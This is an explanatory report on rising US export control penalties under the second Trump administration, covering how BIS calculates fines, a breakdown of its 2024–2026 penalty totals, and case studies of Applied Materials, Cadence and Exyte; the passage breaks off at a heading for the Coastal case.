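# Rising US penalties for export control violations under the second Trump administration

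## How US export controls are enforced and how fines are set

In September 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* that US penalties for export control violations are rising while government training and outreach for companies have slowed. CSIS added that pending legislation could raise fines further.

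Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. The controls discussed here cover dual-use items, such as machine tools and the chips that train AI models, which have both civilian and military uses. Congress set the framework in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), decides on licence applications and punishes violations.

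US export controls cover more than shipments leaving the United States. ECRA also lets BIS regulate the shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") and its transfer from one holder to another within a foreign country. A controlled US chip therefore stays under US law after its first sale, and a foreign distributor that resells it can face a BIS fine. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States can also count as an export.

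### What needs a licence

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the country it goes to, who receives it, and how they will use it. A company that gets one of these wrong can break the law even if it checked the others carefully.

The destination often determines whether exporting advanced AI chips requires a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, to two further groups of countries, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS added those five because of the risk of diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a forbidden user or country, often through a third country. Sales in the five countries to buyers headquartered in the US can be exempt,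 but the exporter has to report them.

The recipient matters because BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports generally need a licence. A US firm may be free to sell a chip-design program to one Chinese customer but need a licence to sell it to another that is on the list. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement, said that BIS nominations had added more than 900 parties to the list in three years, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In September 2025, BIS published a rule to extend these controls to affiliates of listed organisations, but that November it suspended the rule for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

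Use is the hardest of the four for a seller to check. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power added up across chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud fell outside the EAR. Whether an exporter can lawfully ship a server to a given data centre without a licence can now depend on who will rent time on it.

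BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company through a private "is-informed" letter. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before issuing public rules (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). In June 2026 Commerce sent one to the AI developer Anthropic about its Mythos and Fable models and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). AI developers can therefore face the same penalties as chip exporters. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

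### Fines, prosecutions and denial orders

The U.S. Code's *Penalties*, the section of federal law that lists ECRA's unlawful acts, prohibits exporting without a required licence. It also prohibits attempting, causing or aiding a violation, making a false statement to Commerce, and failing to keep required records. Anyone who finances, forwards, stores or services an item while knowing of a violation is liable as well, so banks, freight companies and repair firms can be liable even if they never sold anything.

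This report mostly concerns administrative penalties, which are civil fines that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose without a criminal conviction. They generally require no proof of intent. BIS noted in a 2016 rule that this allows administrative cases in a much wider range of circumstances than criminal ones. A company that misclassifies its own product and ships it in good faith without the required licence has still committed a violation. However, some provisions of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) make knowledge part of the offence. BIS can also revoke a company's licences.

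Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, which the Justice Department, not BIS, prosecutes. The maximum under ECRA is a $1 million fine per violation and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. A convicted person also forfeits the proceeds of the violation and property used to commit it. The same shipment can lead to both a prosecution and an administrative fine. For a large company, the administrative fine may be larger, because its maximum exceeds $1 million for any transaction worth more than $500,000.

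A denial order takes away the right to trade. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*, an official summary, a person under such an order may not take part in any way in a transaction subject to the EAR, and other businesses may not join that person in an export transaction subject to the EAR. A manufacturer that depends on American parts or software could lose far more from a denial order than from a fine. BIS can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing the other side, to stop an imminent or ongoing violation. The temporary order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it, for up to a year if it sees a pattern of repeated violations. After certain criminal convictions, Commerce can deny export privileges for up to ten years.

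### The largest fine the law allows

For each violation, the statutory maximum for an administrative penalty is the greater of a fixed sum and twice the value of the transaction. With V for the value of the transaction in dollars:

Maximum per violation = the greater of $374,474 and 2 × V

Congress set the fixed sum in ECRA at $300,000 in 2018, and Commerce normally raises it each January in line with inflation. It was $364,992 in 2024 and rose to $374,474 on 15 January 2025. It did not change in 2026. The law bases each year's adjustment on the consumer price index for the previous October, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics produced no figure for October 2025 because of the government shutdown. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Russell Vought (2026), director of the White House budget office, concluded that the law offered no other way to calculate an increase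 and told agencies to keep their 2025 levels. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations, still listed $374,474 in August 2026 under *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*.

For transactions worth less than $187,237, the maximum fine per violation is the fixed sum of $374,474. Above that value, the maximum is twice the value of the transaction. If a company makes ten unlawful shipments worth $50,000 each, the fixed sum applies to each shipment, and the maximum for all ten is $3,744,740. A single unlawful shipment worth $5 million has a maximum of $10 million.

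The small shipments carry a much higher maximum fine relative to their value. The ten are worth $500,000 in total, and the company could be fined up to about seven and a half times that amount. The seller of the $5 million shipment could be fined up to twice its value. If the first company had sent all its goods in one shipment, its maximum fine would have been $1 million.

The number of violations matters as much as the value of each, and one export can involve several. An exporter who misclassifies an item may commit three violations by shipping it without the required licence and entering two false statements in the electronic customs filing, one about the item's classification and one about whether it needs a licence. If BIS charged all three for each of the ten $50,000 shipments, the maximum would reach $11,234,220. BIS seldom does this in a settlement, but the possibility gives a company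 a reason to settle.

### From investigation to settlement

The Office of Export Enforcement (OEE), the branch of BIS that investigates violations, may learn of a possible violation from the company itself, in a report called a voluntary self-disclosure, or by other means. Its investigators can demand business records, issue subpoenas, inspect and seize goods, check on a shipment after it arrives, run undercover operations and make arrests.

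OEE then decides how to respond under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, the agency's published guidelines on charges and penalties. It may close the case without action if the evidence is weak or the conduct too minor, or send a warning letter, which describes the apparent violation and urges compliance but carries no fine. Many violations end at this stage because, under the guidelines, isolated, good-faith mistakes and simple carelessness warrant a no-action or warning letter unless there are aggravating factors. In serious cases, OEE can refer the matter to the Justice Department and may still seek its own administrative penalty.

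If OEE decides that a company deserves a penalty, it can draw up a proposed charging letter, which is a draft of the formal accusation. The company can then respond with evidence, dispute that a violation took place, or negotiate a settlement. An internal panel, the Administrative Case Review Board, advises the head of export enforcement at important stages, partly to keep treatment consistent across companies.

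Companies face the most pressure to settle just before OEE files the charging letter with an administrative law judge (an official who hears disputes inside the executive branch). If a case settles before then, OEE generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction. Once the case goes to the judge, the charging letter may include more violations, and the guidelines no longer bind OEE in deciding how large a penalty to seek. According to the guidelines, a company that settles after litigation begins will usually pay more. ECRA entitles the company to notice and an opportunity for a hearing on the record before BIS imposes a civil penalty, but the company has no right to a settlement offer or to the terms another company obtained.

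Besides a fine, a settlement with BIS may include mandatory staff training, outside audits of the company's exports, or a denial order that takes effect only if the company breaks the agreement. BIS can also suspend part or all of the fine for a probationary period. If the company meets the conditions, it does not have to pay the suspended amount, so it may pay less than the fine BIS announced. The guidelines also allow settlements that impose a suspended denial order and compliance conditions instead of a fine. These are for violations that deserve more than a warning but are not egregious and did no serious harm to national security.

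### How BIS arrives at a figure

The guidelines start with a base penalty, whose upper limit depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company disclosed the violation itself. The table applies this rule to the two examples above, counting each shipment as one violation.

| Type of case | Base penalty | Ten shipments of $50,000 | One shipment of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-disclosed | Up to half the transaction value | $250,000 | $2.5 million |
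| Not egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to the transaction value | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Egregious, self-disclosed | Up to half the statutory maximum | $1,872,370 | $5 million |
| Egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to the statutory maximum | $3,744,740 | $10 million |

Disclosure halves the limit in every case, but the effect of an "egregious" label varies widely. The label doubles the limit for the $5 million shipment and multiplies it by about seven and a half for the ten small ones, because their limit is then based on the fixed sum instead of the value of the goods. Relative to its sales, an exporter of cheap components therefore has more at stake in how OEE labels the case than an exporter of expensive machines does.

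The director of OEE decides whether a case is egregious, meaning a "particularly serious violation of the law". The director is to give the most weight to wilfulness or recklessness, what the company's managers knew, and the harm to the aims of the controls. None of these factors has a numerical threshold.

OEE then adjusts the base penalty up or down. The guidelines list four aggravating factors:

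- The violation was wilful or reckless. Concealment, earlier notice that the conduct was illegal, a repeated pattern and the involvement of managers all weigh here.
- The company knew of the conduct or had reason to know. OEE asks whether senior staff were aware, and whether the business was set up so that they would not be.
- The violation harmed, or could have harmed, national security or foreign policy. The sensitivity of the item and the identity of the recipient count, as does whether BIS would normally have refused a licence.
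- The company found a significant violation and deliberately chose not to report it.

Three factors can only reduce a penalty. The first is a good remedial response, such as stopping the conduct immediately, looking for other violations and repairing the company's controls. The second is exceptional cooperation, which includes helping OEE with cases against other people. A company may also earn credit by agreeing to extend the legal deadline for bringing charges, though OEE does not hold a refusal against it. The third is that BIS would probably have granted a licence if the company had applied.

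Other factors can raise or lower the fine. OEE looks at the company's size, experience and record, and at whether it had a working compliance programme at the time. A programme that caught the problem counts in the company's favour, but counts against it if management then stayed silent. OEE also considers penalties from other agencies, and may accept a smaller administrative fine where a court has already imposed a heavy criminal one. It can also set a fine partly to deter other companies in the industry.

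The adjusted penalty can exceed the base amount but not the statutory maximum. Every entry in the table is an "up to" amount, and the guidelines don't assign a percentage to any factor. BIS says it updated the guidelines in 2024 to promote "transparency and predictability", but a lawyer who knows the value of the shipments can work out the limit in each row and still have little idea what the client will pay.

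### The policy changes of 2022 and 2024

Much of this system took its present shape under the Biden administration. The consultancy Ankura (2022) summarised the changes that Axelrod announced in mid-2022. BIS would seek heavier penalties for the most serious violations. It would stop accepting settlements in which a company neither admitted nor denied the conduct, so that other exporters could learn what had gone wrong. It would settle some moderately serious cases without a fine, and would answer minor self-disclosures with a warning or no-action letter within 60 days, leaving investigators more time for serious ones. From 2 June 2022, it also published charging letters when it filed them with the judge, rather than after the case was over.

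In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) issued a final rule that revised its self-disclosure procedures and penalty guidelines. The agency said it wanted penalties to better reflect the seriousness of an offence by linking them directly to the value of the transaction. For a company with large sales, that link affects the fine more than any inflation adjustment to the fixed sum.

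As of late August 2026, the second Trump administration had not amended the 2024 guidelines it inherited, and the fixed sum had not changed since January 2025. The administration has therefore been able to seek larger fines under its predecessor's formula, by choosing bigger cases or by using more of the discretion the formula allows.

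## How much the penalties have risen

Penalties for export control violations rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to written testimony to a House committee by Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS (*FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler 2026). He added that by mid-July 2026 the agency had doubled its 2025 total for administrative penalties.

The figures support CSIS's finding, two months later, that penalties are rising. They show less about how BIS treats a typical violator, because two cases produced about 90% of the 2025 total and a single fine makes up most of the 2026 total. The comparison also starts from a low point. One fine in 2023 was nearly as large as the 2025 total.

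### What the official totals include

Only a third of the $324 million, or $108 million, comes from administrative penalties imposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. The other $216 million consists of criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution (payments to victims) that courts ordered in cases BIS investigated alone or with other agencies.

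The $16 million for 2024 also consists of administrative penalties ($10 million) and criminal penalties ($6 million). Administrative penalties grew about 11-fold in a year and criminal penalties 36-fold. Indictments rose much less, from 112 to 162. Officials describe the overall increase as "18-fold", though their rounded figures give a factor of 20.

Other officials count by the US government's fiscal year, which runs from October to September. In February 2026, David Peters, the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement, reported $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties for fiscal 2025, along with more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). The $192 million matches the annual report's $108.1 million in administrative penalties plus $84.0 million in criminal fines. Forfeitures and restitution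 bring the fiscal-year total to $278.8 million.

That leaves a gap of about $45 million between the fiscal 2025 and calendar 2025 totals. The likely explanation is a forfeiture by Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *News and Updates* page records that Cadence agreed with the Justice Department to $45 million in forfeitures. The annual report's list of fiscal 2025 convictions includes the company's criminal fine but no forfeiture. If BIS counted the forfeiture only in its calendar-year figure, the two totals agree almost exactly.

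BIS reports $108 million in administrative penalties for both fiscal 2025 and calendar 2025. But the fiscal year includes four fines from the last three months of 2024, totaling $4.4 million, that the calendar year does not. Either BIS imposed about the same amount in the last three months of 2025, or it reused the fiscal-year figure. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with 2024.

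For 2026 there is no full official count yet. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), put civil penalties at over $258 million for the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, or October 2025 to mid-April 2026. Five known fines from January to June 2026 add up to about $292 million:

- Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment: $252 million
- Bosch, the German engineering group: $36.2 million
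- Coastal, a small semiconductor equipment manufacturer: $1.7 million
- Exyte, whose case Torres Trade Law's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) discusses: $1.5 million
- Teledyne FLIR, a maker of thermal cameras: $1 million, as reported by Wise (2026), in *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports*

Kessler's "doubled" was therefore an understatement. These five fines alone are 2.7 times the administrative total for 2025.

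| Period | What the total covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar 2024 | Administrative penalties | $10 million |
| Calendar 2024 | Administrative penalties, criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $16 million |
| Fiscal 2025 | Administrative penalties | $108.1 million |
| Fiscal 2025 | Administrative penalties and criminal fines | $192.0 million |
| Fiscal 2025 | Administrative penalties, criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $278.8 million |
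| Calendar 2025 | Administrative penalties | $108 million |
| Calendar 2025 | Administrative penalties, criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $324 million |
| October 2025 to mid-April 2026 | Civil penalties | Over $258 million |
| January to June 2026 | Five known administrative penalties | $292 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them together would count many of the same fines twice.

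### A few cases make up most of the money

Cadence accounts for about $219 million of the $324 million for 2025, assuming that BIS included the company's forfeiture. Cadence's administrative penalty was $95.3 million, and its criminal fine was $78.5 million.

Another $75 million came from a case against Hansen Helicopters and John Walker. A court sentenced both in June 2025 and ordered Walker to forfeit $70.2 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the case under "Helicopter parts to the Philippines", but the charges it gives include aircraft fraud, wire fraud, money laundering and the use of mechanics and pilots without certificates, and none is an export control offence. So almost a quarter of the headline total for 2025 has little to do with how the government punishes illegal exports.

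Without these two cases, the 2025 total would be about $30 million. That is still nearly double the 2024 total, but far less than an eighteenfold increase.

The administrative penalties are just as concentrated. BIS completed 53 administrative actions in fiscal 2025, and only ten carried a fine. Another 29 were orders denying export privileges to people whom courts had already convicted, many for smuggling guns or ammunition. Thirteen actions issued, renewed or amended temporary denial orders, mostly against Russian airlines. The remaining action was a settlement without a fine. BIS also sent 455 warning letters that year.

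The ten fines add up to $108,070,105, which matches the total BIS reported. Cadence's fine is 88% of that. The other nine add up to $12.8 million, not far above the $10 million for calendar 2024.

| Company | Date of order | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | November 2024 | $500,000 |
| Integra Technologies | December 2024 | $3,300,000 |
| Indium Corporation | December 2024 | $180,000 |
| Unicat Catalyst Technologies | December 2024 | $391,183 |
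| Haas Automation | January 2025 | $1,500,000 |
| Alpha and Omega Semiconductor | June 2025 | $4,250,000 |
| Cadence Design Systems | July 2025 | $95,312,000 |
| Andritz | July 2025 | $1,577,397 |
| Luminultra Technologies | September 2025 | $685,051 |
| Hallewell Ventures | September 2025 | $374,474 |

The median fine was about $1.1 million, a tenth of the average. The median of the five known fines from early 2026 is $1.7 million, though with so few cases a single settlement can change it a lot. On these numbers, a company that BIS fines can still expect to pay one or two million dollars, and the increase has been in the largest fines.

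Applied Materials' $252 million settlement accounts for about 98% of the $258 million in 2026 penalties that Sheppard Mullin counted, a larger share than Cadence had of the 2025 administrative total. The firm called this a "record pace" and expected such numbers to become the baseline for future enforcement, but one settlement is weak evidence for that forecast. As of 5 December 2026, the BIS news page showed no penalty announcement after Bosch's on 17 June.

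That page omits some smaller settlements, however. An August press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Reaches Administrative Enforcement Settlement with Plexon, Inc* (2026), describes one of them. BIS alleged that Plexon had exported eight systems for recording neural activity to a party on the Entity List, according to MLex's *US BIS announces enforcement settlement with Plexon Inc* (2026).

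Two other recent penalties do not belong in the BIS total. BAE Systems' US business agreed in August 2026 to pay $36 million over 104 violations of the separate rules for arms exports, as Overton (2026) reported in *BAE Systems fined $36m over 104 US arms export violations*. In November, Appel (2026) reported in *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ "near-miss" non-prosecution agreement for alleged sanctions violations* that the Treasury and Justice departments had imposed penalties of more than $2.5 million on a networking company under sanctions law.

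### What companies actually pay

The totals also overstate how much money reaches the government. BIS counts the full amount of a fine even if it suspends part of the payment. Of the $108.1 million for fiscal 2025, it suspended $49.2 million, or 45%.

Nearly all of that was the half of Cadence's fine that BIS suspended until the company paid its criminal penalty. BIS then included both the administrative and criminal fines in full in its figures. Adding up Cadence's separate penalties gives $219 million, but Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the combined penalties and forfeitures at $140 million. Using the lower figure would reduce the 2025 total to about $245 million.

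Smaller settlements show the same gap. BIS suspended Coastal's $1.7 million penalty because the company had limited ability to pay, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026). It also suspended about $3.6 million of Bosch's fine, as credit for profits the company agreed to give up to the Justice Department.

The first page of BIS's annual report compares penalties "imposed" in 2025 with penalties "collected" in 2024, but BIS probably meant penalties imposed in both years, which would make the comparison fair. The breakdown later in the report labels the administrative penalties for both years as "imposed", and its figures for 2024 add up to the same $16 million.

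### Whether 2024 was an unusually low year

BIS imposed much larger fines before 2024. In March 2017 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE settled with several US agencies over shipments to Iran and North Korea. BIS's share was $661 million, of which it suspended $300 million. After ZTE broke the terms, BIS imposed a further $1 billion in 2018. The disk-drive maker Seagate settled for $300 million in 2023, which Sayari's *2026 Export Control Priorities* (2026) calls the largest penalty in BIS history.

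That ranking leaves out ZTE, and so does BIS's description of the Applied Materials fine as its second-highest ever. Peters more carefully called it the second-largest "stand-alone" penalty, apparently to exclude ZTE, whose 2017 fine was part of a joint settlement with other agencies.

Administrative penalties fell by at least 64% from 2023 to 2025, then roughly recovered in 2026. The 2023 total included Seagate's fine, which alone was nearly three times the administrative total for all of 2025 and slightly more than the five known fines of early 2026 combined.

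The $10 million of 2024 was therefore very low compared with 2023, but less unusual compared with 2021. By early September 2021, BIS investigations of China-related transactions had led to $4.0 million in civil penalties and $1.9 million in criminal fines that year, according to The Star's *US penalties for technology sales to China have soared this year* (2021). Those figures leave out other countries and the last months of the year, but a Commerce official still presented them to a congressional advisory panel as a sharp increase. Totals of this size seem typical of years without a very large settlement.

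The settlements without fines that BIS introduced in 2022 may also have kept the totals down, since these cases take investigators' time but add nothing to the dollar total. BIS was still using them in November 2024, when it settled 94 alleged violations by M&M Wireless and its owners with mandatory training and a suspended three-year denial order.

In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) claimed an "eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration" in monetary penalties. The figure compares 2025 only with 2024. It leaves out 2023, when Biden was also in office and BIS fined Seagate, so the claim is wrong for his administration as a whole.

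Between July 2025 and June 2026, BIS reached settlements of $95 million, $252 million and $36 million with three different companies. These settlements are better evidence of a change than the jump from 2024, because three large cases in eleven months are harder to attribute to chance timing than a single one like Seagate's in 2023.

### Old violations, larger fines

Much of the conduct the current administration is punishing occurred before it took office. Applied Materials made its illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022, and Bosch made its own between September 2020 and September 2024. Teledyne FLIR's alleged violations date from 2017 to 2024, and Plexon's from 2022 and 2023. Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, likewise traced the penalties of early 2026 to long-term investigations. The government generally has five years to bring a case, and complex cases take time, so a new administration's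 first large fines will mostly concern conduct under its predecessor.

Even the fiscal 2025 total includes five fines that BIS issued under the Biden administration, before President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. BIS issued the other five in the eight months that followed, so it did not fine companies more often in those months. Excluding Cadence, the fines totaled $5.9 million before the inauguration and $6.9 million after it.

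The current administration did set the fines for Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch. Fines can be larger because the transactions were larger or because BIS applied its guidelines more severely. Comparing each fine with the value of the goods helps to separate the two. Applied Materials shipped about $126 million of equipment and paid twice that, the most the law allows. In November 2024, BIS had fined GlobalFoundries $500,000 for sending $17.1 million of silicon wafers to a company on the Entity List, or about 3% of their value. At that rate, Applied Materials would have paid $3.7 million.

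The two cases differ in ways that matter under the guidelines, and other fines don't show a consistently lenient administration followed by a consistently strict one. Three days before the inauguration, BIS fined Haas Automation $1.5 million over machine parts worth $29,254, about 51 times their value. The current administration fined Bosch half the value of its shipments, the upper limit for a self-disclosed, non-egregious case. That fine was large mainly because Bosch had shipped $72 million worth of goods. The clearest signs of greater severity are the fines on Cadence and Applied Materials, each at least twice the value of the transactions.

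## The company cases behind the totals

Applied Materials paid the largest fine the law allowed. Exyte, Teledyne FLIR and Coastal each received fines of about a quarter of their legal maximum or less. Intent does not explain the difference, because BIS accepted that Applied Materials had misunderstood the rules but charged Teledyne FLIR with evading them.

These companies and Cadence settled, so no judge tested BIS's account of the facts. Applied Materials, Cadence, Exyte and Teledyne FLIR admitted the conduct BIS described in its charging letters. The account of Coastal's case below is based on BIS's allegations.

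### Applied Materials

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Between March 2021 and June 2022, it sent the core equipment for 54 of them from a subsidiary in South Korea to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, without a licence. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* values those shipments at $118.5 million. BIS also charged the company with two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each, for a total of 56 violations involving equipment worth about $126.3 million.

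SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, and most of them needed no export licence. On 25 September 2020, BIS sent Applied Materials an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence to send SMIC certain items, including this equipment. In December, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the requirement to everything subject to the EAR.

Applied Materials had been preparing for such restrictions since the spring. In a process it called "dual-build," workers in Gloucester, Massachusetts, would partly build the equipment after SMIC placed an order. The company would then ship the unfinished modules and remaining parts to South Korea, finish and test the equipment there, and send it to China. The day after the letter arrived, a managing director told staff to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea. Every other customer continued to receive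 this equipment from Gloucester.

The company also applied for licences to ship to SMIC directly, but it feared losing the customer to foreign competitors while BIS considered the applications. It estimated that it could lose $112 million to $150 million a year in ion implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere.

Applied Materials knew that SMIC was restricted, and its trade compliance staff understood that controlled US parts could not go to SMIC even from another country. But they believed that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product outside US control. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block when a shipment passed their "substantial transformation" checklist.

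BIS rejected this reasoning because substantial transformation is a customs concept that appears nowhere in the EAR. Under the EAR, an item of US origin stays subject to US export controls wherever it goes. BIS concluded that the equipment was still of US origin when it left South Korea, since production had begun in Massachusetts and nearly all the parts had come from there. Some modules had only been stored in South Korea.

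Applied Materials had also relied on the "de minimis" rule, which exempts some foreign-made products that contain US parts. In most cases, such a product falls under the EAR only if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value. BIS replied that the test did not apply because the company had no foreign-made product. Adding parts from Massachusetts to a half-built machine from Massachusetts did not make the machine foreign-made, regardless of how many hours of labour the work took.

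Each finished ion implanter also had an outer enclosure and an automated loading unit, which Applied Materials made in Asia and shipped from Singapore. BIS agreed that those components fell outside the EAR, so the company could lawfully send them to SMIC without a licence, but not the rest of the machine.

BIS limited its reasoning to cases where the overseas factory receives little or no foreign content from outside the United States. A manufacturer that combines American modules with many foreign parts may still be able to use the 25% rule, but BIS did not say how many foreign parts would be enough. Applied Materials gave up its right to judicial review in the settlement, so this case will not produce a court ruling on the question.

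Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) confirms that Applied Materials' fine was the statutory maximum. According to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*, BIS usually accepts less, and often much less, because of mitigating factors. The fine was about 1% of the company's revenue in fiscal 2022.

BIS did not explain in the order how it reached the maximum. Under its guidelines, the base penalty in a non-egregious case could not have exceeded $126 million, so BIS either treated the case as egregious or doubled the base penalty for aggravating factors. Several facts in the order would support a heavy fine. BIS had warned the company individually, senior executives backed the South Korean route, and the company built that route for a single restricted customer. The settlement also does not mention a voluntary self-disclosure.

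Other facts favoured the company. BIS did not charge it with evasion or with acting with knowledge of a violation, which are separate offences under the EAR. In its announcement, Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations. Torres Trade Law, citing BIS's press release, notes that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible had left by the time of the settlement.

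### Cadence

The evidence of what employees knew is much stronger in the Cadence case. Between 2015 and 2020, the company's Chinese subsidiary sold or lent $45.3 million of chip-design products to Central South CAD Center (CSCC). BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* identifies CSCC as an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission supervises. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 for using US components in supercomputers that BIS believed supported nuclear explosive activities.

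The sales included $22.0 million of hardware, $10.8 million of ready-made chip designs and $2.6 million of software. Cadence also lent the customer hardware and related software worth $9.9 million.

Employees in China had many signs of who the customer was. In May 2015, one advised colleagues on what to call CSCC and described the subject as "too sensitive". Technicians installed equipment on the university's campus, which one technician described as a "military based campus". Cadence's database gave the customer's address as 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist, but the university's campus includes 54 Deya Road.

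Some of the information reached senior managers outside the subsidiary. In 2016, the Asia-Pacific vice president wrote to a colleague that CSCC made chips for China's TianHe supercomputer. The subsidiary later sold CSCC more than $43 million of products. In 2020, a credit manager reported finding "literally nothing" about CSCC in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. Another $15.6 million in exports followed.

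Cadence's US lawyers discovered the links in September 2020 and stopped the sales. The company then transferred CSCC's software and chip designs to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that shared staff with CSCC. One Cadence employee called the two companies "the same customer". Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium in March 2021, about a week before BIS put Phytium on the Entity List.

BIS charged Cadence with 61 violations. Fifty-six were for the sales and loans to CSCC, one for the transfer to Phytium and one for an attempt to transfer hardware as well. The other three were for software downloads by Huawei, SMIC and the Russian company Mikron. Cadence had stopped doing business with all three after BIS listed them, but gaps in its systems let them keep downloading. They could not use most of the software because Cadence did not send them the licence keys.

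In the settlement, Cadence admitted that it had "reason to know" who the customer was. BIS (2025) went further in its press release and said Cadence had admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary "knowingly transferred" the technology. The two descriptions are legally compatible because "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. Still, someone who read only the press release would think BIS had established more than it did in the order. Separately, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to criminal export control violations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*.

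The BIS fine of $95.3 million was 2.1 times the value of the sales and loans. It could exceed twice their value because the limit for small transactions is a fixed sum and the other five charges have their own limits. The amounts in the order imply a maximum of at least $93.6 million, so the fine may have been at or near the limit. BIS did not put a value on the products that Cadence transferred, or tried to transfer, to Phytium. If BIS counted them at their original prices, the maximum was tens of millions of dollars higher.

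The criminal penalties came to nearly $118 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement*. Adding the BIS fine brings the total to about $213 million. The $219 million total given earlier is based on BIS's annual report, which appears to put the criminal fine about $6 million higher.

Cadence had to pay less than that because each agency credited payments to the other. Once the company paid the Justice Department, BIS would count the suspended half of the administrative fine, $47.7 million, as paid. Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Pleads Guilty, Fined for Illegal Chip Design Tech Exports to China* (2025) reports that the Justice Department also suspended part of its penalty. Cadence recorded a charge of $140.6 million for the two settlements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cadence Design Admits to Illegally Supplying China, Pays Fine* (2025).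 The credits therefore saved the company about $72 million, including about $25 million from the Justice Department.

Cadence owed BIS only slightly more in cash than its illegal exports were worth. Applied Materials had 30 days to pay twice the value of its transactions.

### Exyte

Exyte, a German engineering group, helps clients design and build chip factories. In 2021 and 2022, its Shanghai subsidiary arranged for suppliers in China to deliver 884 parts worth $2.85 million, including flowmeters and pressure transmitters, to SMIC's Beijing unit, which was building a factory. BIS classifies the parts as "EAR99", its label for goods that it does not list individually and that usually need no licence. These needed one because SMIC Beijing was on the Entity List.

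According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, the subsidiary knew that SMIC Beijing would receive the parts but did not realise that US law applied when a Chinese distributor sold goods to a customer in China. BIS blamed inadequate compliance controls and charged Exyte with 13 counts of causing or aiding a violation. Exyte, which had reported the transactions itself, agreed to pay $1.5 million.

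Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99 Related Violations in China* (2026) gives the statutory maximum as $5,700,060, which would put the fine at 26% of the limit. That maximum is twice the combined value of the goods, but ten of Exyte's 13 transactions, including one for two flowmeters worth $993, were small enough for the fixed sum of $374,474 to apply instead.

Those ten transactions account for $3.74 million of the maximum. The other three add $4.70 million, twice their value, for a total of about $8.45 million. Exyte's fine was about 18% of the maximum.

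### Coastal

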